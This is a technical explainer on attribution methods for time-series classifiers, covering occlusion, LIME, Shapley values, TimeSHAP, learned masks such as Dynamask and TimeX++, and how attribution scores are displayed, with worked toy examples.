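| Replacement | New values | Largest rise | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean of the series | 2.4, 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Noise around the mean (one draw) | 3.4, 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
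| Blur over three steps | 3, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Another series at a higher level | 6, 6 | 4 | −1 |
| Straight line | 2, 2 | 0 | 3 |

Zeros create a drop at the start of the gap and a rise of 2 at the end, which the classifier detects as a smaller spike. The stretch from another series creates a larger rise than the original spike, so the window looks like evidence against the class. Noise adds different jumps inside the gap with every draw, and a blur leaves part of the spike in place. The straight line works best here, but it would give misleading scores for a classifier that detects calm stretches, because the line is itself a calm stretch.

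Replacing a window with values from another real series avoids artificial shapes, but the result then shows what distinguishes this series from that particular one. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore average over ten series from each class. They cite 2019 experiments by Guillemé and colleagues in which real stretches gave explanations at least as faithful as those from constant values, and often more faithful. If the series in a dataset differ greatly, the results can vary between draws, and Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest using averages or noise instead. Other researchers train a model to generate realistic replacements, as in *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*.

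The choice between zero and the average often matters less than the toy example suggests. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared the two on five datasets with four classifiers and usually found little difference. When the results did differ, the better choice sometimes depended on the test. For one classifier of arm movements, the average did better when the test replaced values with those of another class, and zero did better when it replaced them with noise or averages.

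Even a suitable replacement does not help if the classifier relies on something other than local shapes. Removing a spike also weakens certain frequencies in the series, so if the classifier responds to those frequencies, the method credits the spike. Mujkanovic and colleagues also offer a version that removes frequency bands instead of time windows, but the user has to know which version suits the classifier.

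### Switching segments on and off

Occlusion removes one window at a time. LIME, a method from 2016 for explaining any classifier, removes random combinations. Its version for time series has five steps:

1. Cut the series into segments.
2. Create many altered copies, each with a random selection of segments replaced.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
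5. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which segments are present. Its coefficients are the segments' scores.

In the A/B/C example, the average output over all eight combinations is 0.9 with A present and 0.7 without it. If every copy has equal weight, A and B each get a coefficient of 0.2, and C gets 0. If each missing segment instead divides a copy's weight by four, the coefficients of A and B drop to 0.08. As copies close to the original get still more weight, these coefficients approach zero, the same result as deleting one window at a time. In a network that needs both beats, dividing by four gives each beat a coefficient of 0.32. The weights determine how far the scores measure necessity, but users rarely see these weights.

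Guillemé and colleagues adapted LIME to time series in LEFTIST, which uses segments of fixed length and position. An implementation from FZI, a German computer science institute, by default cuts the series into ten equal segments and creates 1,000 altered copies. Ten segments can be kept or altered in only 1,024 combinations, so testing them all would take about as much computation.

Sivill and Flach (2022), in *LIMESegment*, ask what makes a segment meaningful, how to alter a series realistically and which altered copies count as close. Their method cuts the series where neighbouring stretches no longer resemble the same part of it. It measures closeness by dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis to line up two series before comparing them. They report that it outperformed earlier versions of LIME for time series on a variety of tasks.

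LIMESegment uses only three segments, so it can locate the evidence only roughly. Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InteDisUX*, object that three segments allow only eight distinct copies, which gives the linear model little to learn from. But those eight copies cover every way of switching the three segments on and off, so there is nothing more for it to learn. Their more serious objection is that, on a dataset of pedestrian counts, all the altered copies around some series fell into the same class, and LIME gave every segment a score of zero.

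It is also unclear whether "close" should mean neighbouring moments or moments with similar past values. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) raises this question and warns that adding noise to individual values can produce combinations that could not occur.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For a classifier, the members are windows and the earnings are the change in the class score. Suppose we set all windows to their baseline values, then restore them one by one in a random order. A window's Shapley value is the average change in the score when we restore that window, taken over all such orders.

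| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Deleting one window at a time measures only what each window adds when it is restored last, which is always nothing here. Shapley values also count what a window adds earlier in the order, so beats A and B each get credit as evidence when restored before the other, and C still gets none.

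Many orders share the same calculation, because only the set of windows already present matters. If v(S) is the class score with only the windows in set S present, the Shapley value of window i among n windows is:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, |S| is the number of windows in S, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. For A, the four sets are the empty set, {B}, {C} and {B, C}, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. A adds 0.4 to the empty set and to {C}, and nothing to the other two, so its Shapley value is 0.4/3 + 0.4/6 = 0.2.

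The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the actual score and the baseline's score, which is 0.4 here. But, as in the earlier example of the forecasting model f3, an input can get credit for its effect on input combinations that never occur.

Shapley values are closely related to LIME. KernelSHAP, the usual software method, fits the same kind of linear model but gives a copy with k of its n segments present the weight:

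(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from n. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = n, so the linear model has to match the classifier exactly on the baseline and on the original series. When the linear model is fitted with these weights on all combinations of segments, its coefficients are the Shapley values.

### The cost of testing every combination

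Calculating exact Shapley values for n windows takes 2ⁿ runs of the classifier. If each run takes a millisecond, 10 windows take about a second, 20 take 17 minutes and 30 take 12 days.

Sampling random orders makes the calculation practical. A program restores the windows in each sampled order and averages the change each window makes. With 30 windows, 100 orders take about 3,000 runs of the classifier. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the A/B/C example, A adds either 0.4 or nothing, with equal probability, so the typical error is 0.02 after 100 orders and 0.01 after 400.

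Grouping the values before the calculation also saves time. *ShaTS* (2025) compared this with scoring every value and then adding up the scores, using models that detect faults in industrial systems. As the series got longer, scoring every value soon became too slow for real-time use, but the grouped version stayed fast enough.

### TimeSHAP and old events

A bank account's history can contain hundreds of events, of which only a few bear on whether the latest transaction is fraudulent. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent networks that process such histories. Ordinary KernelSHAP alters only the latest event and leaves the network's hidden state unchanged, so earlier events get no credit. TimeSHAP can replace any event in the history with average values from the training data.

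To reduce the number of combinations, it treats old events as a single unit:

1. Split the history into the latest event and everything before it.
2. Calculate the Shapley values of the two parts, which needs only four combinations.
3. Move the split back by one event and repeat until the value of the older part falls below a threshold.
4. Give the older part one joint score, and score each later event separately.

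The search takes time proportional to the length of the history, while each further event in the group halves the number of combinations.

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a network that detects account takeovers, in which a criminal gains control of a customer's bank account. The data contained about 20 million logins, transactions and changes to account settings. They used TimeSHAP to explain 1,000 histories that the network had flagged as fraud, with up to 32,000 combinations per explanation.

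| | No grouping | Threshold 0.025 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of units to score | 182.1 | 32.9 | 19.7 |
| Median number of units | 138.5 | 14 | 9 |
| Histories short enough for exact calculation | 10% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Spread over ten runs (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 1.71 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

They chose the threshold of 0.025. The scores still varied considerably between runs, although scores close to zero can inflate this measure of spread.

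The latest event accounted for an average of 41 per cent of the network's score, so explaining only that event would have left out more than half of the score on average. In one history of 286 events, the network gave a fraud score of 0.84. A change to the account settings four events before the current transaction contributed 0.48, and the transaction itself only 0.001. The change came just before a login and a transaction, a sequence that fraud analysts recognise from stolen accounts.

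The analysts' agreement makes the explanations plausible, but a later audit is better evidence that they were faithful. TimeSHAP had given the customer's age a high score, and the audit found that the network raised more false alarms about older customers.

However, grouping old events can hide their individual effects. If one old event raised the score by 0.3 and another lowered it by 0.3, their joint value could fall below the threshold even though the network used both. The method is therefore safest when old events have little effect individually as well as together.

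### Choosing the segments

Changing how a series is divided into segments can change a window's Shapley value, even if the window and the network stay the same. Suppose a series has three windows, and keeping any one or more of them raises the class score by 0.4. Each window then has a Shapley value of about 0.13. If a user merges the first two windows into one segment, that segment and the third window each get a value of 0.2, so the third window's score rises by half.

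The number of segments involves a trade-off. Mujkanovic and colleagues show an example in which the evidence lies in two steep rises, but overly long segments hide this. Using many short segments makes the scores noisy when the number of samples is limited. The team chose one segment for every five time steps, up to 30, and tested 1,000 altered copies per explanation.

Where to divide the series is even less obvious. *TS-MULE* (2021) notes that time series are hard to divide without knowledge of the subject, whereas software can divide a photograph into regions that usually match objects. Many algorithms nevertheless search for natural boundaries in time series, such as changes in the average or in a repeating shape.

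Papadeas and colleagues compared seven algorithms for dividing a time series into segments with simply cutting it into equal lengths. They computed Shapley values for the segments on datasets of arm movements, hand gestures, eye movements, physical exercise and the brightness of stars. Of the four classifiers they used, only one, a residual network, was deep. Equal-length segments usually did at least as well as the best alternative and required no extra computation.

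One reason is that most of the algorithms produced segments of fairly even length. The exception was the star data, which has 4,767 time steps per series. Three algorithms cut these series into some very long and some very short segments. For the residual network, these three did worse than the others when the test replaced values with noise around the overall average, but better when it replaced them with the average itself, so the results don't show whether uneven segments are better or worse for such data.

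Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the number of segments matters more than the algorithm. Their results support the claim about the algorithm, but they report no experiment that varies the number of segments. The trade-off that Mujkanovic and colleagues describe makes the conclusion plausible.

They also found that dividing each segment's score by its length improves the scores of uneven segments. Their tests rank individual time steps, so they have to turn segment scores into step scores. Copying a segment's score to each of its steps favours long segments. For example, the steps of a 20-step segment with a score of 0.3 rank above those of a 2-step segment with a score of 0.2. Dividing by length gives 0.015 and 0.1 per step, which reverses the order, and the step scores still add up to the segment's score. This improved the test results in the vast majority of cases, especially for the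 algorithms with the most uneven segments. It made practically no difference when segments had equal lengths, since the ranking stays the same.

### Learned and refined segments

The papers introducing three newer methods claim that better segments do lead to better explanations. In *SHAPEX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) train a separate network to find short patterns that help distinguish the classes. To explain a decision, their method, ShapeX, marks the stretches that match these patterns and computes a Shapley value for each, replacing removed stretches with straight lines.

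On four artificial datasets with planted patterns, ShapeX scored between 0.61 and 0.81 by the area under the precision-recall curve, the measure also used for TimeSliver. The best competing method on each dataset scored between 0.25 and 0.64. On real heartbeats with marked regions, ShapeX scored 0.72 and the next-best method 0.66. Replacing the learned segments with equal-length ones made the explanations worse on two UCR datasets.

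These results are good evidence that learned segments can find short, distinctive patterns. But ShapeX learns its patterns from the class labels, so they reflect class information in the data and may miss what a particular classifier uses. If a network relied on a faulty electrode whose signal matched none of the patterns, ShapeX would have no segment to credit. Its performance also depends heavily on the training objective. Without the term that keeps the patterns different from one another, the score on heartbeats fell from 0.72 to 0.37, while replacing the straight lines with zeros lowered it only to 0.71.

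A follow-up method adjusts the segments to the rest of the series, because a spike may mean something different during exercise than at rest. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.89 on the four artificial datasets, compared with 0.69 for ShapeX. On the heartbeats, the score rose only from 0.72 to 0.74, and ShapeX did better on two other measures.

InteDisUX uses the classifier to choose the segments. It cuts the series into many equal pieces and adds up the integrated gradients in each. It then repeatedly merges two neighbouring segments, choosing the pair whose merger makes adjacent segments differ most in shape, as long as a faithfulness score does not fall. To calculate this score, it time-reverses the most important segment and measures how much the probability of the correct class drops.

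Tran and colleagues tested InteDisUX on 12 UCR datasets with five kinds of deep network. It had a higher faithfulness score than LIMESegment and two other LIME methods on all 12. But InteDisUX uses this same score to guide how it merges segments, and merging can raise the score simply by making the most important segment longer. When they removed this guidance and scored both methods' segments with integrated gradients, the merged segments beat LIMESegment's on only 6 of the 12 datasets. Replacing LIME with integrated gradients on LIMESegment's own segments improved the result on 11 datasets. In these tests, how the segments were scored seems to have mattered more than where the series was cut.

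SOFI, the method in *Sparseness-optimized feature importance for time series classification* (2026), leaves the choice of segments to experts where possible. It searches for the order of removal that makes the classifier's performance fall fastest. If the segments' effects add up, only one order is best. Otherwise there can be several, as in the A/B/C example, where removing A and then B is as good as removing B and then A. The paper reports explanations up to 16 times more faithful than those of competing methods and 1.4 times sparser, meaning that they highlight less of the series. The figure of 16 is a best case, and SOFI has an advantage in any test that rewards a rapid fall in performance, because it searches for one.

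*Implet* (Meng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) instead scores every time step first and then marks continuous runs of high scores as segments, so the choice of segments cannot affect the scores. Any errors in the scores carry over to the segments.

The success of equal segments does not contradict the ShapeX results. The algorithms that Papadeas and colleagues tested look for changes in the series without using the class labels or the classifier, and an obvious change may be irrelevant to the classifier's decision. ShapeX uses the labels, and finding exact boundaries raises its score on tests with planted patterns. In deletion tests on real data, exact boundaries improve the score less if the evidence is spread out, and short equal segments can approximate most boundaries.

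Settling the question would require an experiment that changes only the cuts and keeps the classifier, the number of segments, the replacement values and the scoring method the same. It would also need a measure of success that none of the methods optimises. Meanwhile, equal segments are a sensible default, and users can check them by moving all the cuts by half a segment and repeating the calculation. If a window's importance then disappears, it probably came from where the cuts were placed.

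## Learned masks and learned replacement values

Mask-learning methods search for the important values, whereas occlusion, LIME and Shapley methods test windows chosen in advance. A mask assigns each input value a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the value and 0 replaces it. The mask for the 30-day stock table has 150 numbers, and the method searches for a small set of cells that is enough to preserve the network's decision. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes masking as the dominant approach to explaining time-series models, and learned masks as more successful than versions of LIME and SHAP.

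### How Dynamask fits a mask

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, adapted this idea from image research. Their method, Dynamask, fits a new mask M for each decision by minimising:

L_e(M) + λ_a L_a(M) + λ_c L_c(M)

- L_e is the error, which measures how far the classifier's output on the altered series differs from its original output.
- L_a is the size penalty. The user chooses a fraction a of the values to keep. The method sorts the mask's numbers, compares them with a list in which a fraction a are 1 and the rest are 0, and adds up the squared differences.
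- L_c is the smoothness penalty, the sum of all jumps |m_{t+1,d} − m_{t,d}| between neighbouring time steps.

The weights λ_a and λ_c set how much the two penalties count. With four time steps, one channel and a = 0.5, three possible masks have these penalties:

| Mask | Size penalty | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

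The size penalty favours clear choices between keeping and replacing, and the smoothness penalty favours unbroken windows.

Dynamask usually replaces values with a blur, which is a weighted average of the same channel over time. To replace the value at step t, it gives the value at step t' the weight exp(−(t − t')² / 2σ²), where σ = σ_max × (1 − m) and m is the mask value at step t. A mask value of 1 leaves the measurement unchanged, and lower mask values blur it more. In the series 2, 2, 2, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, a mask value of 0 on the spike with σ_max = 1 turns the 5 into about 3.2.

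The fitting works as follows:

1. Set every mask value to 0.5.
2. Blur the series according to the mask and run the classifier on the result.
3. Compute the objective and its gradient with respect to each mask value.
4. Move each mask value against its gradient, add a share of the previous move, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
5. Raise λ_a slightly and return to step 2, typically for 1,000 rounds.

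Step 4 of the published pseudocode adds the gradient, which would increase the objective, so the sign has to be reversed. λ_a typically grows from 0.1 to 100. The early rounds mainly find the values that preserve the output, and the later ones push the mask towards 0 and 1. The procedure needs the network's gradients as well as its outputs.

To find the smallest mask that works, a user can fit masks for several values of a and take the smallest one whose error stays below a threshold. Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted 50 masks per series in one experiment.

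Another test of Dynamask used artificial series with three channels and a hidden state that switches between two values. The label at each step depends on one channel in the first state and on another in the second, so a third of the values matter. Dynamask marked 32 per cent of the values as important, while integrated gradients marked 87 per cent. Their areas under the precision-recall curve, which measures only how well the values are ranked, were much closer, at 0.85 for Dynamask and 0.79 for integrated gradients. Dynamask's main advantage was therefore that it separated important values from unimportant ones more sharply.

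### Masks that exploit odd inputs

The search accepts any altered series that produces the right output, including one unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a classifier predicts "spike" whenever the series rises by at least 2 from one step to the next, and the method replaces masked values with zeros. Keeping only step 7 of the series above gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, which contains a rise of 2. This mask preserves the prediction and is as small as one that keeps the real spike, but the value at step 7 is ordinary.

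A blur avoids this artificial jump but can cause a different error. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) gives the example of a trace with regular spikes, where only a larger spike at the end matters. Blurring one of the regular spikes breaks the rhythm and may change the output, which makes the blurred spike look important. A better replacement would be another regular spike.

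### ExtrMask and ContraLSP

Enguehard's method, ExtrMask, trains a small recurrent network to produce the replacement values while it fits the mask. If NN(x) is that network's output, the altered series is m × x + (1 − m) × NN(x), and the method minimises:

λ₁ Σ|m| + λ₂ Σ|NN(x)| + error

Without the second term, the network could copy the original series, and the mask could then be zero everywhere without changing the classifier's output. On a version of the hidden-state test, lowering λ₂ from 1 to 0.1 reduced the recall score, which measures how many of the important values the mask finds, from 0.75 to 0.08.

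ExtrMask outperformed Dynamask on a network that predicts deaths in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care measurements. When Enguehard replaced the top-scoring 20 per cent of values with zeros, accuracy was 0.975 with Dynamask's scores and 0.943 with ExtrMask's (lower is better). But a version of ExtrMask that used zeros as replacements reached 0.951, so about three quarters of the improvement did not require learned values. Enguehard attributes this to zero being the average over all patients in these data, whereas Dynamask uses averages of the patient's own values. Many measurements hardly change during a stay, so a patient's own average still reveals a lot.

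On average, the masks gave more weight to later measurements. As a separate check, Enguehard masked the last 12 hours, and the network no longer predicted death for any of the patients whose deaths it had predicted before. The masks have no sign, so they cannot show whether a value raised or lowered the predicted risk.

In *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that blurred and learned replacements can stay close to the original values and so still contain evidence for the class. Their method, ContraLSP, trains the replacements to resemble contrasting series. It divides the replacements into two clusters and pulls each replacement towards the opposite cluster. The clusters are meant to represent different classes, but the method does not use class labels, so the clusters may not match the classes. The researchers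 acknowledge that this may make the contrast too weak.

ContraLSP also uses a small network to smooth the mask according to the trend of the series. The smoothing seems to have helped more than the contrast did. On two artificial datasets, removing the contrast lowered the precision scores from 0.98 to 0.97 and from 0.90 to 0.88. Removing the trend smoothing lowered them to 0.92 and 0.77.

### FIT and WinIT

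Some models update their prediction at every time step, such as a hospital monitor that estimates a patient's risk each hour. A user of such a model may want to know which new reading caused the latest change. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed FIT for this purpose:

1. Train a generator, a model that learns to produce realistic next measurements from past ones.
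2. Record the model's prediction before and after the new readings arrive.
3. Keep the new reading of one channel, let the generator draw values for the other channels that fit the past and the kept reading, and average the predictions over many draws.
4. Compare the three predictions.

If p_before, p_after and p_kept are the predicted probabilities in steps 2 and 3, the score is:

KL(p_after ‖ p_before) − KL(p_after ‖ p_kept)

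KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how far q is from p, and is zero when the two are equal. The first term measures the whole change in the prediction, and the second measures the part that the kept reading does not explain.

Suppose the estimated risk rises from 0.2 to 0.8 when three new readings arrive. The whole change is then 0.83.

| Reading kept | Risk with only this new reading | Unexplained | FIT score |
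|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Blood pressure | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Temperature | 0.1 | 1.36 | −0.53 |

The heart rate alone accounts for almost all of the rise. The temperature has a negative score because it alone would have moved the prediction in the opposite direction.

FIT scores a reading only by its effect on the prediction at the time step when it arrives. If a fever at hour 3 doesn't change the predicted risk until a blood test at hour 5, the fever gets no credit. WinIT, the method in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021), adds up a reading's effects on all predictions within a window of N steps. With N = 3, the fever's score includes its effect at hour 5.

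Neither method suits a classifier that reads a whole series and makes one prediction. The stock network has no prediction for day 10, and padding ten days of prices to 30 would give it an input unlike its training data. The generator can also cause errors. In the test with three small forecasting models described earlier, FIT and WinIT both gave a score of zero to an input that the model plainly used.

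Early results depended heavily on which values counted as important. Tonekaboni and colleagues counted only the relevant value when the hidden state changed, and FIT scored 0.17 and integrated gradients 0.04 on the area under the precision-recall curve. Crabbé and van der Schaar counted the relevant channel at every step, and integrated gradients scored 0.79 while FIT scored at most 0.70. Scores are generally higher when more values count as important, but the reversed ranking suggests that FIT is better at detecting changes in a prediction than at finding the reasons for a stable one.

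### TimeX and TimeX++

Fitting a separate mask for every decision is slow. TimeX (Queen et al., 2023) trains an explainer network once, and this network then produces a mask for any new series in a single run. TimeX replaces the removed values with random noise. Because the original classifier was not trained on such series, TimeX also trains a copy of it to behave on each masked series as the original does on the complete one.

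Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TimeX++*, point out two drawbacks. Making the copy requires access to the classifier's design and weights, and two networks can behave alike without relying on the same values. Their own method keeps the original classifier and trains a second network to turn the noise-filled series into a realistic one. The training objective has four aims:

- The classifier should give the new series the same label as the original series.
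- The new series should resemble the training data.
- It should stay close to the noise-filled series.
- The mask should keep roughly a chosen share of the values, in unbroken stretches.

TimeX matches a copy of the model to the original, while TimeX++ matches the original model's predictions on two versions of a series. A later paper, *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), extends TimeX++ to counterfactual explanations, which show how a series would have to differ to get another label.

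### Masks that give away the class

An explainer that sees the whole series can encode the predicted class in the shape of its mask. For example, it might learn to keep days 1–10 whenever the stock network predicts a rise and days 21–30 whenever it predicts a fall. Real prices move more smoothly from day to day than random noise, so the copy in TimeX could learn to detect which stretch is real. The copy would then agree perfectly with the original network, even if the kept days contained no evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues call this the signalling issue.

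TimeX++ avoids this problem because the original classifier never trained on masked series and so never learned the code. But the network that makes the series realistic does train on them. It could learn that real values in the first stretch mean "rise" and add a realistic rise to the rest of the month. The requirement to stay close to the noise-filled series limits this but does not rule it out. A user could test for it by filling the gaps with a generator trained separately from the explainer and checking whether the classifier's decision stays the same.

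Dynamask fits each mask separately to a fixed classifier, so it has no second network that could learn such a code. The fitting can still produce a mask that relies on how the classifier responds to unusual inputs.

### Sufficient masks and necessary masks

A mask that preserves a decision shows that the kept values are sufficient, not that they are necessary. In the earlier example, windows A and B each contain an abnormal heartbeat. The smallest masks depend on how the network combines the two beats:

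| | Either A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set that preserves the decision when kept | A or B | A and B |
| Smallest set that reverses the decision when deleted | A and B | A or B |

In the first network, a preserving mask may highlight only beat A, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that the diagnosis depends on it. Fitting both kinds of mask would distinguish the two networks, which Shapley values cannot do.

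Dynamask can test more than sufficiency because it also has a deletion version, which Crabbé and van der Schaar used in their hospital experiment. In Enguehard's test, however, switching ExtrMask to a deletion version lowered its precision score from 0.89 to 0.35, although it found more of the important values. Enguehard suspects that changing a prediction is a less clear goal for the search than preserving one.

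*Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, July 2026) combines the two aims in a method called TimePNS. TimePNS first trains an explainer whose masks preserve decisions, along with a model that describes each series by hidden factors that influence one another over time. It then changes one factor at one moment, works out the effect on later factors, rebuilds the series and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. Finally, it adjusts the explainer to favour the factors that caused large falls.

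In one recording from an epilepsy dataset, Ma and colleagues kept only the half of the time steps that each method ranked highest, and the prediction stayed the same for every method. Removing those same steps lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.001 for TimeX, 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS, so the classifier did not depend on the half that TimeX chose. This is a single illustrative case, but removing the values TimePNS chose also did the most damage on average in all three real datasets they tested.

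TimePNS changes one factor at a time, so it may still miss redundant evidence, as deleting single windows does. Its recall was lower than TimeX's on two of three artificial datasets, which is consistent with missing redundant evidence, but Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation. They list the computation needed to change factors repeatedly as a limitation.

Their main medical example also shows how easy it is to confuse the two concepts. In a heart attack, one part of the trace rises in some leads and falls in the opposite ones. Ma and colleagues write that either pattern alone can preserve the diagnosis, but that masking the rise reverses it. The fall is still present when the rise is masked, so both statements can hold only if something else in the trace counts against the diagnosis.

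### Later comparisons

Two later papers compared several of these methods on transformers. Huang and colleagues tested them on real heartbeats, and Ma and colleagues tested them on three artificial datasets with planted signals. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for each dataset.

| Method | Heartbeats | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | FreqShapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
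| WinIT | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| TimeX | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| TimeX++ | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| TimePNS | – | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

On the heartbeats, integrated gradients scored 0.42, ahead of both Dynamask and WinIT. The early success of these two methods on recurrent networks therefore does not seem to carry over to transformers, although both papers also introduced a rival method.

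Dynamask's results have varied widely even on similar data. On versions of the hidden-state test, its precision score was 0.88 in its own paper, 0.71 in Enguehard's and 0.36 in the ContraLSP paper. Enguehard attributes some of the differences to faults in Dynamask's original code.

Huang and colleagues found that the trained explainers TimeX and TimeX++ tend to mark unusually high or low values as important. In one pair of artificial datasets, TimeX++ scored 0.64 when the planted patterns stood out from the rest of the series but only 0.37 when they had the same height. The score for integrated gradients fell much less, from 0.44 to 0.36.

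### Switching off learned components

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) changes learned components of the series instead of time steps. It trains a sparse autoencoder, in which an encoder network describes a series as a combination of a few components from a large learned set, and a decoder network rebuilds the series from them. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt series, plus a penalty for each active component. Each component has a learned threshold, and strengths below it are set to 0. If the threshold is 0.3, a strength of 0.2 becomes 0, while a strength of 0.5 is unchanged.

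TimeSAE measures a component's effect by changing its strength or switching it off, rebuilding the series and running the classifier on the result. It then averages the change in the output over a dataset. A component can represent a property of the whole series, such as a frequency, which no mask over time steps can isolate. The rebuilt series should look more realistic than a series with a gap, because the training objective rewards realistic reconstructions. But the components have no names, so the user has to work out what each one represents.

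Oublal and colleagues prove that the method ranks the effects of two changes correctly if its approximation errors are small enough. How small they must be depends on the difference between the two effects, so the theorem does not guarantee that a particular trained autoencoder is accurate enough. The researchers also call an explanation faithful if it can be used to predict the model's output. By that definition alone, a mask that only reveals the class would count as faithful, so the tests that change components matter more than how well the components predict the output.

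## How window explanations are displayed

Explanation methods produce numbers, which users usually see as a coloured chart or a short text. The same attribution can look different depending on how a designer draws it, so even a faithful one can mislead.

### The main forms

| Display | Easy to see | Hard or impossible to see |
|---|---|---|
| Heat strip behind the trace | Where scores are high, and what the trace does there | The line itself, if the colours are strong |
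| Trace coloured by score | The same, with nothing behind the line | Stretches of line in pale colours |
| Shaded windows above a threshold | A short list of windows | Windows just below the threshold |
| Time-by-channel grid | Which channel counted, and when | The measurements |
| Two-colour signed map | Evidence for and against the class | Small scores of either sign |
| Overlay of a contrasting example | A change that would alter the decision | Other changes that would also alter it |
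| Simplified trace | A rough shape that keeps the class | Which part of the shape counted |
| Written summary | The main points, in words | Errors in the text |

In *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, Schlegel and Keim (2021) reviewed published charts and found drawbacks in most of them. Heat strips take non-experts longer to read when the line is small and the strip is large. Colouring the line avoids this, but a scale from white to red can make the line hard to see. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead drew a pipe around the line. The pipe gets thicker and changes colour as the score rises, so less important stretches of the line remain visible.

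A time-by-channel grid has one coloured cell for every number in the input. For the stock table, it would have 5 rows and 30 columns. It could show that volume on day 12 counted towards "rise", but not whether volume was high or low that day. Plotting the scores as a separate line below the trace makes their sizes easier to compare, but the user then has to match time steps between two plots.

Schlegel and Keim note that high scores are often right next to low ones. This puzzles both experts and non-experts, because they expect a network to learn patterns over time rather than isolated points. Designers may be tempted to smooth such scores.

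### Ten scores and four pictures

Suppose a method divides the 30-day stock series into ten windows of three days and scores each window's contribution to "rise". The table shows the original scores and three common ways of processing them. Rescaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so the results run from 0 to 1. Smoothing replaces each score with the average of that score and its immediate neighbours.

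| Window | Original score | Sign dropped | Rescaled to 0–1 | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 | +0.03 |
| 3 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.27 |
| 4 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| 5 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| 6 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.61 | +0.47 |
| 7 | +1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | +0.57 |
| 8 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | +0.43 |
| 9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.39 | +0.10 |
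| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Windows above 0.6 | 7 | 4, 7 | 6, 7, 8 | none |

Dropping the sign makes window 4 look like the second-best reason for predicting a rise, although it is the strongest evidence against one. Rescaling gives window 4 the colour for "unimportant" and gives window 10, which contributed nothing, a medium colour. Smoothing moves the strongest negative score to window 3, whose original score is positive.

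The last row shows what a user would see if the chart shaded only windows above 0.6. Each of the four versions highlights a different set of windows, although the attribution and threshold are the same.

### Why rescaled colours mislead

Rescaling each example separately can make windows with nearly equal scores look very different in importance. In the earlier example of two sine waves with different frequencies, the correct heat map is uniform. If the class score is 1.0 above the baseline, a method might estimate the five windows' contributions as 0.199, 0.201, 0.200, 0.200 and 0.200. Rescaling turns these into 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The chart then makes one window look crucial and another irrelevant, although the difference between them may be only estimation error.

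Rescaling also removes information about how large the original scores were. Dividing all ten scores in the table by 100 would produce the same picture, even though scores that small would mean the windows hardly affected the decision.

For the same reason, users cannot compare colours between two rescaled charts. Suppose the scores in another month run from 0 to 0.02. In the first month, the darkest colour stands for 1.0 and the middle colour for 0.1. In the second, they stand for 0.02 and 0.01. A dark window in the second month may therefore have contributed far less than a pale one in the first.

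Similar problems arise when comparing methods. The software library that Höllig, Kulbach and Thoma (2022) present in *TSInterpret* includes one method with scores from −1 to 1 and another with scores from 0 to 1. They gave the two methods different colour scales because they saw a high risk that people would misread a shared scale.

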